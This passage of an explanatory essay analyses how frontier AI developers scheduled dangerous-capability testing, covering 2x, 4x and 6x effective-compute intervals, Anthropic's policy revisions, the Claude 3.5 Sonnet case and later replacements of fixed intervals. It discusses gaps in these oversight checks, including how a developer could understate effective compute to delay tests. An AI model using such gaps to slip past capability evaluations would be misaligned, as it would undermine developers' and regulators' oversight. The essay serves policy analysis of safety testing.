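|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
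| 4x | 2.0x | 3.3 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6x | 2.4x | 2.6 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Testing at every K-fold increase in effective compute takes ln 100 / ln K tests over a 100-fold increase. If effective compute grows 9x a year, the tests are 12 × ln K / ln 9 months apart. Because growth compounds, one 6x step equals about 2.6 steps of 2x, so moving from a 2x to a 6x interval reduces the frequency of tests by a factor of about 2.6 rather than 3.

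When effective compute grew at its normal pace, the three-month rules would have required tests well before the 4x or 6x rules did. The compute rules mattered most during a large training run, when effective compute can grow very quickly.

Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and that the run takes 100 days at a steady rate. If effective compute rises in proportion to the operations carried out, the new model draws level with the old one after one day. The schedules then call for tests on these days:

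- Every 2x: days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64
- Every 4x: days 4, 16 and 64
- Every 6x: days 6 and 36

The early tests are the hardest to finish in time. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic aimed to complete a full assessment and decide what to do within about a month. If testers spent 30 days on a copy of the model saved on day 4, the model in training would have 8.5 times that copy's effective compute by the time they finished on day 34. If the saved copy was exactly at the warning level, the model would reach the end of a 6x buffer on day 24, ten days before the results.

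A company can avoid this by pausing the run or using quick tests first. Anthropic planned to start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and run slower ones only if a model did well. It also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training began.

Partly trained models are hard to judge. A copy saved before the learning rate has come down can look weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute, and it lacks the later fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning on these copies before testing them, and relied on the buffer to cover what the tests might still miss.

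### Anthropic's move to six months

Anthropic changed its schedule in version 2.0 of the policy, on October 15, 2024, and kept the change in version 2.2. A model now needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. Anthropic defined this as either at least 4x the effective compute, measured with automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

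If neither condition applied, the policy required no further tests. A company could not avoid the trigger by releasing many small updates, because each model was compared with the last fully assessed model, not the last release. For example, three successive 1.5x updates make 3.4x, and a fourth makes 5.1x, which is over the limit.

Anthropic measured the improvements after pretraining in months because it had no better measure. The company said that the old three-month deadline had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of version 2.0, presents the revision as the result of a year's experience with the policy.

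Anthropic also gave up the fixed 6x buffer. It thought the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the gap between a model and a dangerous level should be. Instead, its staff had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve before the next round through further training and better techniques. They also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast.

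This is more honest than a precise buffer that nobody could verify, but it allowed more growth between tests. At Anthropic's informal rate of 3x a year, six months of post-training improvements equal about 1.73x. A model just short of both triggers could therefore have gained 4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9x since its last full assessment, which is more than the old buffer.

Full assessments became more demanding at the same time. Anthropic had to describe the most likely ways someone could misuse the model and show with tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from a version without safety training. If the company couldn't make this case, it had to treat the model as if it had reached the dangerous level.

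Under the same policy's 1x limit on training, Anthropic would pause a pretraining run once the new model matched one that needed stronger security than the company had, and could resume it when that security was in place. The safeguards for public release did not have to be ready, because customers can't misuse a model that is still in training, although it can be stolen. If a model was just below a dangerous level, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

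### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, while version 1.0 of its policy was still in force. According to the company's model card addendum, the model had less than 4x the effective compute of the last model to be fully tested, so the compute rule didn't require a new round of tests. But it scored 64 per cent on Anthropic's internal coding test, up from 38 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, the company's best earlier model. In the test, models had to fix a bug or add a feature in an existing program, following a written description.

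The share of tasks the model failed fell from 62 to 36 per cent, a drop of about two fifths. Someone using the models for programming would probably have considered this a large improvement, but it was below the trigger.

Much of the gain may have come from post-training. The model may have improved more at coding than at predicting text in general. Or the test may have been at a difficulty where a modest improvement turns many failures into successes. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because Anthropic didn't publish the model's exact effective compute or a curve of coding score against compute.

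The case also doesn't show that the model was dangerous. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks and for acting without supervision, but fixing a bug from a clear description is far from either. Anthropic chose to run safety tests on the model even though the 4x rule didn't require them, and kept it at AI Safety Level 2. The company's judgement was enough here, but a company under more commercial pressure could have cited the rule to justify skipping the tests.

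The policy's three-month rule was meant for improvements of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about three and a half months after Claude 3 Opus, so the rule would have triggered tests at about the right time, even though the compute measure did not. Under the later six-month rule, neither elapsed time nor compute would have triggered them.

### Were the intervals too wide?

One objection to these intervals is that a lot can change within one. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 4x step lowers the reducible loss by about 22 per cent and a 6x step by about 27 per cent. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a model has also learned to help a novice make a weapon. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly instead of growing steadily, a warning test 6x away may show nothing, and only shorter intervals would help.

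Critics also object to promises that don't bind. Google wrote only that it was "aiming" to test every 6x, called the framework exploratory, and planned to put it into practice by early 2025. It could therefore have missed the interval many times in 2024 without breaking a promise. OpenAI made a firmer promise in its public announcement, saying it would test all its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Mowshowitz worried instead that a company can satisfy a list of requirements without caring about their purpose, which would make the requirements worthless.

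Outsiders can't check a developer's effective compute figure, so a developer that wanted to delay a test could measure it on text where its new model had improved less and still claim to have followed its rule.

Frequent testing is also of little use if the risk threshold for stopping training is too high. If a company lets training continue until a model is extremely dangerous, extra tests before that point won't stop it. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* on the Effective Altruism Forum summarises the 2x rule as a minimum testing frequency and praises making development depend on test results. But its author later withdrew most of the praise and hoped that OpenAI would lower its risk thresholds.

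The main argument against a 2x interval is the time testing takes. If a full round takes a month, a 2x interval would keep testers busy about a quarter of the time if effective compute grows 9x a year, and more than half of the time if it grows 81x. With a 6x interval, those shares would fall to about a tenth and a fifth. The same specialists also have to design new tests as models outgrow the old ones. Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that this workload is a real problem.

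Measurement error also limits the benefit of shorter intervals. If estimates of effective compute can be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a test meant for 2x could happen anywhere between 1.4x and 2.8x. A 2x rule would therefore be less precise than it appears, though the company would still test more often than under a 6x rule with the same error.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if some tests are quick and others thorough. A company can run automated tests many times during training and save the month-long assessments for models that do well on the automated ones. Anthropic had already planned something like this in 2023. On this view, the 2x, 4x and 6x rules can't be ranked by their numbers alone, because a quick test at every 2x increase may reveal less than a thorough one at every 6x increase.

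### What replaced the intervals

OpenAI dropped the 2x rule from the section on when to test in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. Under this version, the company tests any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. This includes every frontier model planned for release and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if it is used only inside the company. It also includes smaller updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly capable.

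Whether OpenAI tests a model during training now depends on its forecasts. If it predicts that the model could pose a severe risk before release, it chooses a suitable point in development to test it. Otherwise, the framework requires tests before deployment, which may come long after the model has passed 2x.

OpenAI said it could now release better models more often because advances in reasoning brought out new abilities with less training than before. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, supported by occasional deeper investigations. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes these investigations as a check that the automated tests measure the right things. OpenAI didn't present this as an argument against effective compute, but a trigger based on the scale of training misses such improvements, so they are probably part of the reason for the change.

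The new framework also measures acceleration in time instead of effective compute. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as critical if, for several months, AI produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators that covers models under the EU's AI Act, still depends on legal thresholds for raw compute.

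Google removed the 6x interval in version 2 of its framework, in February 2025. It had planned to have the original rules in operation at about that time, so the 6x schedule may never have been fully in force. Google said it would instead regularly test its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. In version 3, in September 2025, it added a further risk assessment for later versions of a model that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

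Version 3.1, from April 2026, uses the term "material capability change assessments". The trigger is now a change in what the model can do rather than a multiple of effective compute. Google apparently hasn't published a reason for dropping the number. The new approach can catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, but it gives outsiders no figure they can use to challenge Google's view of what counts as material.

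Anthropic's 4x rule lasted longest. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

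A new model can require a risk analysis between reports. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model's risks are significantly greater. These rules set deadlines for publishing, whereas the 2023 schedule determined when the company had to test, including during training.

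The policy now mentions effective compute only to illustrate what it would mean for the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic didn't specifically explain why it dropped the 4x interval, but it said it changed the policy's structure because AI was developing too fast to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. The policy therefore asks for a strong overall argument that the risks are acceptable, instead of relying on fixed levels. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it feared that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead.

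At a growth rate of 9x a year, effective compute increases 1.7x to 3x in the three to six months between Risk Reports, so the new schedule leads to a review sooner than the old 4x rule would have. At 81x a year, the increase is 3x to 9x, and only the extra analyses for significantly more capable models would guarantee a review before the next report. Anthropic's policy gives no number for "significantly".
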